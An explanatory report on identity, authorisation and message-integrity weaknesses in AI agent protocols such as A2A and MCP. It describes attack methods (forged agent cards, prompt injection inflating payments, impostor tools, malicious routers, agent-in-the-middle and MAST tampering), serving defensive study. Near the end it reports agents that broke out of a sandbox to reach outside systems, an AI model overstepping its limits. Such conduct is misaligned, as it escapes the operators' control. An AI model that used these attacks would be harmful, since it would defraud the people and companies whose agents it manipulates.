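TLS protects the card only while the client is fetching it from the supplier's own domain. A signature lets the client verify the contents later, even if the copy comes from a registry or has been on the client's disk for weeks. It can also protect against someone who breaks into the supplier's web server, provided that the supplier keeps the signing key elsewhere.

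### A valid signature from a stranger

A more careful attacker copies the card, changes the address, generates a new pair of keys and signs the altered card with the private key. They also put a download address for the matching public key in the header. A client that follows the header will fetch the attacker's key and find that the signature is valid, but this only proves that the attacker signed the altered card.

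The outcome depends on where the client gets its keys:

| Card the client receives | Client downloads the key named in the card | Client uses a key it already holds for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Accepts | Accepts |
| Changed address, old signature | Rejects | Rejects |
| Changed address, stranger's signature | Accepts | Rejects |
| Changed address, no signature | Rejects if signatures are mandatory | Rejects if signatures are mandatory |

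The purchasing company could store the supplier's key when it opens the account. Or it could accept only keys hosted on the supplier's domain, if somebody has confirmed which domain that is. Both methods rely on a check made outside the protocol. Ghumare makes the same distinction, advising clients to verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

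Even with a stored key, an old card can fool a client, because A2A does not require a card or its signature to carry an expiry date. Suppose the supplier moves its agent to a new domain and lets the old domain lapse. An attacker can buy the old domain, obtain a certificate for it and circulate the old card. Every check succeeds because the supplier's signature is genuine and the address is unchanged. The supplier can prevent this by retiring the old signing key when it moves, but clients must then learn that the key is no longer valid.

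### What A2A 1.0 requires

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must", "should" and "may" with fixed meanings, so readers can sort its protections by how binding they are.

| Protection | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in production | Required |
| Server authenticates every request | Required, under the login rules the server declares |
| Client refuses expired or revoked signing keys | Required when verifying a card |
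| Client checks the server's TLS certificate | Recommended |
| TLS 1.3 or later | Recommended |
| Client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Client fetches public keys over a secure connection | Recommended |
| Owner signs the card | Optional |
| Client keeps its own store of trusted keys | Optional |
| Deciding which organisations to trust | Left to the operator |
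| Deciding what a logged-in agent may do | Left to the operator |

Checking the TLS certificate is only a recommendation, which is odd because encryption is of little use if the client doesn't know who is at the other end. In practice, standard software libraries check certificates unless a developer turns the check off.

Clients should verify the signature on an agent's card before they trust the card, but agents don't have to sign their cards. A purchasing agent that follows this recommendation strictly cannot deal with any supplier whose card is unsigned, which puts pressure on its owner to relax the check. AG2 leaves both signing and verification off until a developer enables them.

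### Replacing and revoking keys

A supplier that replaces its signing key on schedule can publish a card with two signatures, one from the old key and one from the new. AG2 accepts a card if any of its signatures verifies, so clients that have only the old key keep working while their owners install the new one.

This overlap is dangerous if someone has stolen the old key. The thief can sign a card with it, and any client that still trusts the old key will accept that card, whatever else the supplier has published. The supplier has to withdraw the key, and clients have to stop trusting it.

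A2A forbids clients to verify with a revoked key, but its signing rules don't set out how a client learns that a key has been revoked. If the client downloads keys from the supplier, the supplier can delete a stolen key from its list, though a client that keeps a copy of the list for a day could accept forgeries for up to a day. A key that an engineer typed into the purchasing agent's settings protects against the stranger, but it is the slowest to revoke, because somebody at the supplier has to contact the company and somebody there has to act on the message.

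### Signatures stop at the card

An A2A message has fields for an ID, the sender's role, the content, and optional references and extra data, but none for a signature. The artifact that carries the finished quote has no signature field either, so the company has no lasting proof of the price, even with a signed card and TLS.

The two companies can add such proof themselves. The supplier could send the quote as a signed document, or both sides could agree on an A2A extension that puts a signature in each message's metadata. Either method would also reveal changes made by an intermediary.

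### Decentralised identifiers and Agora

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open standard that makes identity its lowest layer. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a type of name standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. The DID points to a document containing the owner's public keys, and the owner controls it without applying to a central registry. When the supplier's agent signs a request or reply, the purchasing agent looks up the DID document and uses the public key in it to verify the signature.

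Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, rate ANP the strongest on identity of the four protocols they examined, and say that DIDs leave almost no room for confusion over names. Each DID is unique, but an attacker can create one as easily as a pair of keys, then describe its owner as the chair supplier. The purchasing agent can be certain that it is talking to the holder of that DID and still be wrong about which company that is. Anbiaee and colleagues also warn that malicious agents in ANP's open discovery could imitate reputable ones or claim valuable abilities to attract work.

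Some DIDs are also only partly decentralised. The did:web method stores the identity document on an ordinary web domain, so it depends on domain registrars and certificate authorities, just as an A2A card does. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists did:web among the identity schemes based on the domain name system.

Agora addresses the different problem of how agents that have never met can agree on a way to exchange data. They negotiate in ordinary language and record the result in a "protocol document" that other agents can reuse. For example, the purchasing agent and a new supplier might agree on the fields of a quote and the order in which to send them. Anbiaee and colleagues note that agents in Agora declare their own identities and need not prove them, and a forged document could spread to many agents before anyone noticed. ANP's negotiation layer could use Agora,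 and ANP's identifiers would then supply the proof of identity that Agora lacks.

### Testing three protocols, November 2025

Two studies have compared the security of agent protocols. Both combine experiments with judgements based on documents, and these two kinds of evidence deserve very different weight.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared A2A with CORAL, which combines messaging with blockchain payments, and with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a simpler web-based standard. They listed 14 weaknesses and ran 50 trials each on CORAL's official server and on an ACP simulation they built, in which they deliberately left signature checks incomplete to imitate a careless deployment. They did not test A2A and judged it from earlier publications.

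The CORAL results are the most informative because they come from software the project had released. CORAL gives agents decentralised identifiers and cryptographic wallets, but the server failed to check who was connecting to a session's live message stream. In all 50 trials, an attacker who knew the session's ID got in with the wrong secret key. In all 50, an attacker also got in under an invented agent name that was not on the session's member list. The server logged the mismatch but kept the connection open.

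The same server rejected every altered or replayed message, because it accepted messages only through a connection already open for that session. It also kept each session's data hidden from other sessions. But Louck and colleagues sent forged messages from outside and did not intercept live traffic. They say an attacker who gets into the message stream might be able to pick up the connection's ID and use it to get past the defence against forgery, but they left this for future work.

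With optional signatures not fully enforced, the ACP simulation let altered and replayed messages through and leaked made-up passport numbers. The same can happen in a deployment set up that way, but the researchers chose this setting, so the simulation is little evidence of how common it is in real deployments.

Louck and colleagues then combined their findings into an "exposure score", adding one point for each confirmed weakness and half a point for each partial one. A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. The ranking is not very reliable. All 12 of A2A's "confirmed" weaknesses come from reading rather than testing, while seven of CORAL's 14 entries are marked "theoretical" because nobody tested them. At most seven of CORAL's entries could therefore be confirmed or partial, yet nine were counted in its score.

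### Rating four protocols, February 2026

Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, examined MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. Most of their study is threat modelling, a structured way of reasoning about what could go wrong. They listed 12 weaknesses across setup, operation and updates. For each protocol, they rated how likely an attacker was to exploit each weakness and how much harm would follow, both from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two:

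risk = likelihood × impact

A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. An easily exploited weakness (3) that does moderate damage (2) scores 6, which is high risk.

For the setup stage, when agents establish their identities, MCP and Agora were rated worst, A2A in the middle and ANP best. The ratings are expert opinions based on the protocols' designs, because the protocols had seen too little public use to provide records of real attacks. At least one rating rests on a mistake. Anbiaee and colleagues state that A2A cards are not cryptographically signed, although the protocol had allowed signing for about seven months by then. Their criticism would hold if they had said signing was optional.

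In their one experiment, an MCP client had access to two servers offering a payment tool with the same name, one genuine and one run by an attacker. The researchers counted how often the client sent the payment request to the attacker.

| How the client chose | Situation | Requests sent to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Genuine server listed first | 0 |
| First in the list | Attacker listed first | 100 |
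| Best-matching description | Genuine server has the better description | 0 |
| Best-matching description | Attacker has the better description | 100 |
| Random choice between equal matches | Attacker has copied the description | 52 |

The results of 0 and 100 follow directly from the rules the researchers gave the client, and 52 is about what a coin toss would produce, so these figures don't indicate how often commercial products pick the wrong server. The experiment does show that a client following a reasonable-looking rule can send a payment request to an impostor without anyone breaking into a computer or intercepting a message. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to its provider with a certificate or signature. The purchasing agent would then look for "the payment tool signed by our bank" instead of any tool called "payment".

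Both studies came out before A2A 1.0, which the project finalised around March 2026. Version 1.0 defined card signing more precisely but kept it optional, so the main criticism of A2A's identity checks still applies.

### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains standards such as TLS, publishes Internet-Drafts on agent identity and discovery. Anyone can submit a draft, so publication does not mean the IETF has endorsed it. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

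*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual draft from February, proposes agent cards that can be shown in part. In this technique, called selective disclosure, the issuer signs hashes of the card's fields instead of the fields themselves. The agent then shows whichever fields it chooses, and the reader hashes them and compares the results with the signed list. For example, a supplier's agent could show any visitor its name and address but show its wholesale services only to existing customers.

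The format can also include a proof that whoever presents the card holds a particular private key. An ordinary signed card is valid no matter who presents it. With this proof, a thief who copied the card could not present it as their own, although the reader would still need to know whether to trust its issuer.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from July, distinguishes between discovery before a task starts and discovery during it. The difference is important for security. If the purchasing company chooses its suppliers in advance, an employee can check each one and store its key. When the agent searches for a new supplier halfway through a task, nobody has checked that supplier, and the agent can rely only on the card and whatever can be confirmed through the directory.

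### Central registries or decentralised identity?

A2A lets clients search catalogues of agents but does not define a standard way to run or query those catalogues. In 2025, A2A Project's *agent discovery* described such a standard as possible future work, and Ghumare still listed its absence among the protocol's gaps in September 2026.

Unlike a signed card, a central registry could have staff who check company documents before listing a supplier, refuse duplicate names, and remove an impostor for everyone at once. The purchasing agent could also check in one place whether a key was still valid. A registry provides these benefits only if it does this work. The MCP registry could not tell a server's routine move to a new host from a takeover. In part of the MCP experiment, the client read its list of servers from a registry-style directory, and the attacker received every payment request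 because its filename came first.

Registries also concentrate risk. Someone who breaks into one could redirect every agent that relies on it. Louck and colleagues warn that attackers could also flood an open registry with false entries until genuine ones became hard to find. Competing firms would have to agree on who runs a registry and who can be expelled from it.

A decentralised identifier lets the supplier keep the same identity when it changes platforms, and no outside company can delete it. But the supplier has to look after its own keys, and if it loses them, there may be nobody with the authority to restore its identity. CORAL's server also shows that even sophisticated identifiers do nothing if the software that admits agents does not check them.

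DIDs and registries compete less than their supporters suggest. A DID ties a key to a name, and a well-run registry ties the name to a company, which is the step that the stranger exploited with the signed card. For regular suppliers, the purchasing company needs neither, because it can confirm a supplier's key by telephone when it opens the account and then store the key. The case for a registry is strongest when the agent looks for suppliers the company has never dealt with. A cautious company would then let the agent collect quotes but have a person approve the first order.

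## How are users' messages, approvals and permissions protected?

A service can use an access token to check which user an agent is working for and what kind of action that user has allowed. The token does not normally include the details of the request, such as a spending limit, so an agent with a valid token can still buy the wrong thing. The 2026 versions of MCP and A2A protect tokens and credentials better than earlier versions, but they leave developers to decide what a user's approval covers.

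### Where a spending limit can get lost

Suppose the manager logs in to the agent platform and tells the purchasing agent to "buy 20 chairs for under 3,000 euros". The login identifies the manager, and TLS protects the message on its way to the platform, although the platform's operator can still read it. The spending limit is in the model's input.

To place the order, the agent calls a tool on an MCP server. The call contains the tool's name and a few values, such as a product code, a quantity and a price, but it might not identify the manager or include the limit. *Why MCP security is different* points out that MCP does not by itself pass the user's identity from the application to the server. An access token can provide it, but authorisation is optional in MCP. If every employee's requests use the same API key, the server cannot distinguish the manager's requests from an intern's.

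The purchasing agent then uses A2A to ask the company's finance agent to pay the supplier. Suppose a prompt injection in the quote has raised the amount to €4,200. The finance agent can verify that the request comes from the purchasing agent, which often asks for payments, but it has no record of the €3,000 limit. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* uses a similar case to explain the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its greater authority on behalf of a sender that lacks it. To avoid this, the finance agent has to check whether anybody authorised this particular payment, as well as who sent the request.

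That check is hard to automate. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, notes that an A2A message has no field naming the operation the sender wants. The receiving agent works out the operation from free text, and a security program between the two agents has nothing definite to compare with its rules.

| Step | What the receiver can verify | What can get lost |
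|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | The manager's login | Nothing yet, but the limit is only text in the model's input |
| Purchasing agent to order server | The token or key sent with the call | The manager's identity, if staff share a key, and the limit |
| Purchasing agent to finance agent | The purchasing agent's credentials | The manager's identity, the limit and the purpose of the payment |

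### How an agent gets an access token

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. In the chair order, the agent's software is the client and the order server is the service it wants to use. An authorisation server, which could be the company's own login service, issues the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange for remote servers:

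1. The client calls the order server without a token. The server refuses and directs the client to a file that names its authorisation server. The refusal should also list the permissions, called scopes, that the call needs.
2. The client generates a random secret *v* and computes its hash, *c* = SHA-256(*v*). It then opens the authorisation server's page in the manager's browser, passing along *c*, the scopes and the order server's address.
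3. The manager logs in and agrees. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
4. The client sends the code and *v* directly to the authorisation server, which hashes *v*, compares the result with *c* and returns an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the order server checks it each time.

Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot use it without the secret *v*. This technique is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). MCP clients must use it, and must stop if the authorisation server does not advertise support for it.

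The manager's token might contain the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The company's authorisation server |
| Whom does it represent? | The manager |
| Which service is it for (its audience)? | The order server |
| What does it allow (its scope)? | Creating orders |
| When does it expire? | 15 minutes after issue |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies an access token from a log can use it until it expires. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short lifetimes for access tokens. A client may also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without asking the user again. This makes a stolen refresh token more useful to a thief, and authorisation servers must regularly replace refresh tokens for clients that cannot keep a secret, such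 as apps on users' own machines.

Scopes limit what a stolen or misused token can do, but they tend to accumulate. If an agent tries to cancel an order without the required scope, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then request a wider token. The new request should include every scope the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. Over time, the agent may hold far more authority than its current task requires. A client that receives no guidance about scopes at the start requests everything the server lists, so if that list is too broad, the token is too broad from the first login.

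A token whose scope is limited to creating orders still allows an order for either 20 chairs or 2,000. To enforce the manager's €3,000 limit, the order server must get the limit from a source the model cannot change and compare it with the order's total before placing the order. Model Context Protocol lists relying on a token's scopes without this kind of check among the common mistakes.

### Confused deputies and forwarded tokens

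An attacker can sometimes turn a server into a confused deputy without stealing a password. Model Context Protocol describes the danger for MCP servers that connect many client programs to one outside service, such as an accounting system:

1. The manager connects through the server and agrees to give it access to the accounting system. The accounting system's login page stores a cookie in the manager's browser to remember that consent.
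2. An attacker registers a program of their own with the server and sends the manager a link that starts a new login.
3. The manager clicks the link. The login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The server sends the resulting code to the attacker's program, which exchanges it for a token and acts as the manager.

The accounting system cannot tell the two programs apart because the server uses the same client ID for every program. To prevent the attack, the server itself must ask the user to consent to each program separately before it sends the user to the accounting system. Its consent page must name the program, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code.

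A server can create the same problem by forwarding tokens. Suppose the order server has to reserve money in the finance system and passes on the manager's token. The finance system should reject it, since the token's audience is the order server. If the finance system doesn't check the audience, any service that receives one of the manager's tokens can use it there, and so can an attacker who breaks into any of those services. The finance system's logs may also list the wrong program as the source of the requests, which makes investigation harder.

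MCP forbids servers from forwarding tokens, though the registry census suggests that about 0.5% of servers forward users' credentials to another service. The order server is supposed to obtain a separate token issued for the finance system. But that token may identify only the order server, so the manager's identity can be lost again. AGNTCY gives an example of a token that would keep both identities. It names the user as the person represented and includes a nested list of the agents acting on that user's behalf. The format is only an illustration, and AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet.

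### The issuer check in MCP's July 2026 version

The MCP version dated 28 July 2026 addresses an attack on the client, which may be registered with a dozen authorisation servers at once. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that an attacker only needs to make the client attribute one server's reply to another, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

In such a mix-up attack, the manager adds a price-comparison tool whose authorisation server belongs to the attacker. When the manager tries to log in, the attacker's server redirects the browser to the company's genuine authorisation server. The manager sees a familiar page and approves the request, and the genuine server returns a code. The client still treats the attacker's server as the issuer of the code, so it sends the code there, and the attacker exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends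 the secret *v* to the attacker along with the code.

Lauber (2026) proposed the remedy that MCP adopted. Before opening the browser, the client records which authorisation server should answer. The reply should contain an "iss" value identifying the server that issued the code. The client compares the two character by character and stops if they differ. In the example, the client recorded the attacker's server but the reply identifies the company's, so the code never leaves the client.

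The check works only if the honest server includes its identity, "iss", in its reply, which the July text recommends but does not require. When "iss" is missing, the client must reject the reply if the server has announced that it always includes the value. Otherwise, the client proceeds without protection. The project expects to make the value compulsory in a later version.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also ties a client's own credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. If the order server switches to a new authorisation server, the client must register again and must not reuse its old ID and secret. Otherwise, an attacker who changed the order server's settings could collect a secret that still worked at the original authorisation server.

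### Questions from servers and the end of sessions

An MCP server sometimes needs an answer from the user, such as confirmation of a price. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July, the server could send its question while the original call stayed open. Now the server ends the call with a list of questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. Servers may ask questions this way only when the client has called a tool, read a resource such as a file, or fetched a prompt template.

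In May, Model Context Protocol presented this rule as a guarantee that a user is never prompted "out of nowhere", because every question traces back to something the user or the user's agent started. Including the agent's actions weakens the guarantee. If a prompt injection causes the agent to call a malicious tool, the tool can question the user without breaking the rule, even though the user never asked for anything that would lead to the question.

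The same version removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a server could issue a session ID at the start of a connection and use it to link later requests to that session. Each request is now independent, mainly so that companies can spread traffic over many machines without sharing session records between them. If a server has to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it creates an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary value in later calls.

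These changes moved several security tasks from the protocol to the people who write servers. If a server accepts any valid basket handle, anyone who guesses or copies the manager's handle can change the order. The Model Context Protocol project tells developers never to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each basket under both the handle and the user's ID, taken from a verified token. The project considers it an advantage that the model can see handles and pass them from one tool to another, but this also means an attacker could use prompt injection to try to make the agent reveal one.

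Confirmations also need protection. When the order server asks the manager to approve 20 chairs for €2,940, it can put the order details in a string called requestState, which the client returns with the manager's answer. A compromised client could change the quantity to 200 after the manager has agreed. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects what the server does or allows, the server must protect it, for example with a message authentication code.

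The example in the May announcement asks the user "Delete 3 files?" and includes a requestState that decodes to a plain list of the files, with no authentication code. If developers copied it, a client could replace the list after the user agreed. The example in the final text is marked as cryptographically protected.

The server also has to guard against replay, the reuse of an approval. It should include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the original request in the protected string, so that nobody can use the approval for another person or another order. But until the approval expires, a client could still submit an approval for 20 chairs twice and receive 40. To make each approval work only once, the server has to record which ones have been used and share that record among all its machines. For purchases, the developer therefore has to rebuild some of the shared storage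 that the new design was meant to make unnecessary.

### In-task authorisation in A2A

A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. The finance agent might need the manager's approval for a payment, or a token for the bank. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)*, the finance agent changes the task's state to "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. The purchasing agent can refuse the request, correct it, obtain the authorisation itself, or change its own task to the same state and pass the request up. In a longer chain, each agent passes the request up until it reaches someone who can decide.

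A credential should not travel back through the agents that relayed the request for it. If the manager's bank token came back through the purchasing agent to the finance agent, both could read it, and so could every other agent in a longer chain. Anyone who can read a bearer token can use it, so a compromised agent could make its own payments, and the bank would see a valid token each time. A2A therefore requires agents to receive credentials outside the A2A messages unless the parties have agreed on another method. For example, the finance agent could send the manager to a login page that returns the token directly to the finance agent over HTTPS.

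In an older version of A2A Protocol, 0.2.1 from 2025, the client obtained the new credentials and sent them in a later request. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, a gateway product for version 0.3, looks for the access token inside the message. Where companies still pass credentials this way, version 1.0 recommends binding each credential to the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting any sensitive contents so that only that agent can read them.

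A small drawback of sending the credential directly is that the finance agent may resume work as soon as it has the token, without notifying the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent has to subscribe to updates or keep checking the task. Otherwise, it could tell the manager that a payment is still waiting after the money has been sent.

A2A 1.0 does not define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Ghumare reports that the specification includes two further restrictions: the change of state does not itself authorise anything, and an agent cannot by default reuse a credential from one pause for later requests in the task. However, AGNTCY places both in a working draft rather than the 1.0 release. A company using 1.0 has to write these rules into its own software.

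AGNTCY wants to fill the gap with permission tied to one task. Such a permission would specify the agent, the task ID, the allowed action and the resource it affects, and would expire with the task. It would work only for an agent holding a particular private key, so a thief couldn't use a copied token. For a payment, it would also need to specify the supplier and the maximum amount. It could not include "find good chairs at a fair price", because a bank cannot check a payment against a goal written in prose.

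AGNTCY also suggests an A2A extension in which the sender states the operation it wants, such as "pay invoice". The receiving agent could then apply a rule written for that operation. Because the statement could be false, it can narrow the sender's existing permissions but not expand them. If the work exceeds what the sender declared, the receiving agent must refuse or ask for authorisation. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

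### Misleading approval prompts

An approval protects the user only if the screen accurately shows what will happen. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is requesting information and to let the user decline. Servers may not use an ordinary form to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. They must instead send the user to a web page, and the client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it.

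Model Context Protocol describes a phishing attack in which every page the victim sees is genuine. Alice asks a legitimate server to connect to an outside service and receives a link for approving the connection. She sends the link to Bob, who also uses the server. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account and approves. The server then gives Alice's account Bob's access to the outside service. Inspecting the address would not have helped Bob, so the server has to check that the person who opens the link is the one who requested the connection.

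The consent screen can also name the wrong program. MCP is replacing automatic client registration with client ID metadata documents. Under this system, a client's ID is a web address where the authorisation server reads the client's details. This ties the client to a domain and spares the purchasing company from registering separately with every supplier. But when the client runs on the user's computer, the document cannot prove which program will receive the authorisation code. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious program can present a well-known client's ID, and the user will see that client's name.

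A server also has limited evidence that a person approved anything. With an ordinary form, the client sends the word "accept" with no signature from the user, and a compromised client can send it without showing the form. For stronger evidence on a large purchase, an order server can send the manager to its own website, check the login there and display the order itself. A compromised client could still open the page, but it could not approve the order without control of the manager's logged-in browser.

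Model Context Protocol explains how these attacks work but gives no figures on how often they occur or how many people fall for them.

### Approval fatigue

Users who see too many requests may stop reading them. Model Context Protocol warns that people abandon consent screens with long lists of permissions, but gives no data. In Motwani's simulated office, careless approval tripled the success rate of attacks on Llama 4 Maverick. However, Motwani chose how often the simulated user approved bad requests, so the experiment does not show how real managers behave.

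Repeated requests favour the attacker even when the user is fairly careful. If a manager approves each bad request with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.1 and ten requests, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which is unlikely. A manager who refuses two strange payments may become suspicious and stop the agent, while one who has already approved 30 harmless requests that morning may be less careful.

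### Approving each action or granting narrow permission in advance

Per-action approval works best for rare decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse and depend on facts nobody had when the task began. For example, before a first payment to a new bank account, the manager can telephone the supplier, a check that the software's rules wouldn't cover. Supabase, a database company quoted in the July announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), wants its tools to confirm with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. Such requests should be infrequent enough for people to read them.

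AGNTCY argues that the approver needs to see both the original goal and the exact action now requested. Its current product sends the approver's device a notification that shows the calling agent, the service and the tool. That would not be enough for the chair order, because the manager couldn't tell from it whether the order was for €2,940 or €29,400.

Narrow permission is better for frequent actions that a program can check. The company could allow one order from an approved supplier, for at most €3,000 in total, before midnight. The program applies the same limit to every request, so an attacker cannot get around it by asking repeatedly. The limit covers total spending because a limit of €3,000 per order alone would let the agent spend €5,800 on two orders of €2,900.

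Permission granted in advance is often much broader than this. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once and gives employees access through their existing groups. This removes repeated login screens and lets the company manage access in one place, but it does not tie that access to any task. AGNTCY's own policies are narrower because administrators can allow, forbid or require approval for each tool by name, and a change can take effect on the next call. However, an agent allowed to use the ordering tool can still use it for any purchase, whether or not anyone requested it.

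AGNTCY cites a July 2026 incident to argue for task-bound permission. OpenAI's agents, given a security test to solve, broke out of their sandbox and reached Hugging Face's systems. The incident is good evidence that an agent may use illegitimate means to pursue a legitimate goal. It is weaker evidence that task-bound permission would prevent this, because the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and a token limited to one task restrains an agent only at services that check the token.

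The purchasing company can combine methods, letting the agent place the single order within the limit and having the order server ask the manager about anything outside it. The server should build that question from the order itself, showing the supplier, the total and the account to be paid. If the agent's model writes the question instead, a prompt injection that has changed the order can change the question as well.

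## Can messages be altered on the way between agents?

Anyone who controls a gateway, queue or shared store that handles a message in readable form can change it before the next agent sees it. TLS protects messages from someone tapping the network, but only up to the point where the encrypted connection ends. In experiments on two common frameworks, attackers who controlled one agent's incoming messages achieved their goal in 41% to 99% of tasks, depending on the task and on how the agents were connected. The final receiver can detect such changes by checking the sender's signature on the message, but A2A messages still have no field for a signature.

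### Where a message can be read or changed

Many groups of agents run inside a single program and exchange messages through ordinary function calls, so an attacker has to break into the program or its computer to alter them. When the agents run on different machines or belong to different firms, their messages pass through more intermediaries.

| Place | What it does | What someone who controls it can do |
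|---|---|---|
| Network | Carries data between machines | Delay or drop messages, and also read and change them if there is no encryption |
| Gateway | Receives messages and sends them on over a new connection | Read, change, copy or drop them |
| Broker | Decides which agents should receive each message | The same, and send messages to the wrong agents |
| Queue or mailbox | Holds messages until the receiver is ready | Change them while they wait, reorder them or deliver them twice |
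| Shared store | Lets several agents read the same pool of messages | Change an entry for every agent that reads it later |

MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company with a team of agents, uses a shared pool of this kind. He, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that most frameworks let agents act on unverified messages.

### Why TLS does not protect the whole journey

TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity over a single connection only, and a message may need several (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024, *HTTP Message Signatures*). For example, a supplier's agent might send a quote of €140 per chair through a gateway. The gateway decrypts the quote, checks the supplier's login, and encrypts the quote again for a second connection to the purchasing agent. Someone who controls the gateway could change €140 to €190 while the quote is decrypted. Both connections would still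 pass every TLS check, because TLS only protects the quote while it is encrypted.

The gateway is the legitimate end of the purchasing agent's connection and has a valid certificate, so the certificate check that *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends for preventing man-in-the-middle attacks does not help here. Mutual TLS would only prove to each firm that it is connected to the gateway.

The best evidence of real abuse comes from API routers, which connect agents to the companies that run their models. These routers have the same access as the gateway in the example, although they do not sit between two agents. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the traffic. Another 17 used Amazon cloud credentials the researchers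 planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but that rate is weak evidence about a gateway that a company runs itself or buys from an established vendor. It may also understate how many routers in the sample misbehave. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain that a router can wait for a keyword or a number of requests before it misbehaves, so a short test finds nothing. A router can also replace a package name in an installation command with a malicious lookalike, which gets past a filter that checks only the download site. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that the count covers routers and does not measure what agents did with the altered replies.

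### The first agent-in-the-middle study

An agent-in-the-middle attack alters messages between agents in transit without compromising either agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack and tested it on groups of GPT-4o agents built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks. The attacker could read and change the messages going to one victim agent, but could not tamper with any other agent or link. The attacker knew the group's task, but not which models it used or how its agents were connected.

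The attack repeats a short cycle:

1. The attacker's own language model reads the messages on their way to the victim.
2. It judges how well its previous instructions worked, then writes a new one that suits the victim's role.
3. The victim receives the instruction and replies to the other agents, which spreads the attacker's influence.

In some tests, the attacker tried to make the group refuse the task. In others, the attacker tried to make it move its answer to a multiple-choice question four letters along, for example from A to E, or, in programming tasks, add a function that scanned the user's files. The table gives the attack success rates on AutoGen for biology questions and for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

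| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Add the function, HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refuse, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refuse, HumanEval | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

In the chain, each of three agents passed its work to the next. In the tree, pairs of agents talked with each other and reported to a parent agent. In the complete layout, all three agents could talk to one another. The random layout had four agents linked at random.

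Layout made a large difference only when the attacker wanted a wrong answer. The questions have four options, so "E" is an obvious mistake that agents may catch when they discuss their answers. The extra function leaves the rest of the program working, so the other agents have less reason to object.

The attack's success also depended on the victim's position. In the complete layout, the success rate for changing biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the last agent to speak instead of the second. In the tree, it rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the victim was a parent agent. An attacker whose instructions offered little authority or evidence did much worse, succeeding 13.6% of the time in the complete layout.

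He and colleagues then tried two complete applications that write software. On MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of tasks, whichever agent they targeted. On ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it worked 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, and only the technology officer and the programmer help write the code. Strict limits on what each agent may contribute therefore seem to help, but they do not protect the agents that do the sensitive work.

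The researchers gave the attacker access to the messages instead of breaking TLS or a gateway. The reported success rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed once an attacker has access, not how likely an attacker is to get it.

### MAST's small changes over many rounds

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes MAST (Multi-round Adaptive Stealthy Tampering), an attack that is harder to notice than an instruction to refuse every question. The attacker controls some of the links between agents, watches those links for a long time and makes small edits to messages over several rounds. Each edited message must stay close to the original in meaning and wording, as measured by two similarity scores.

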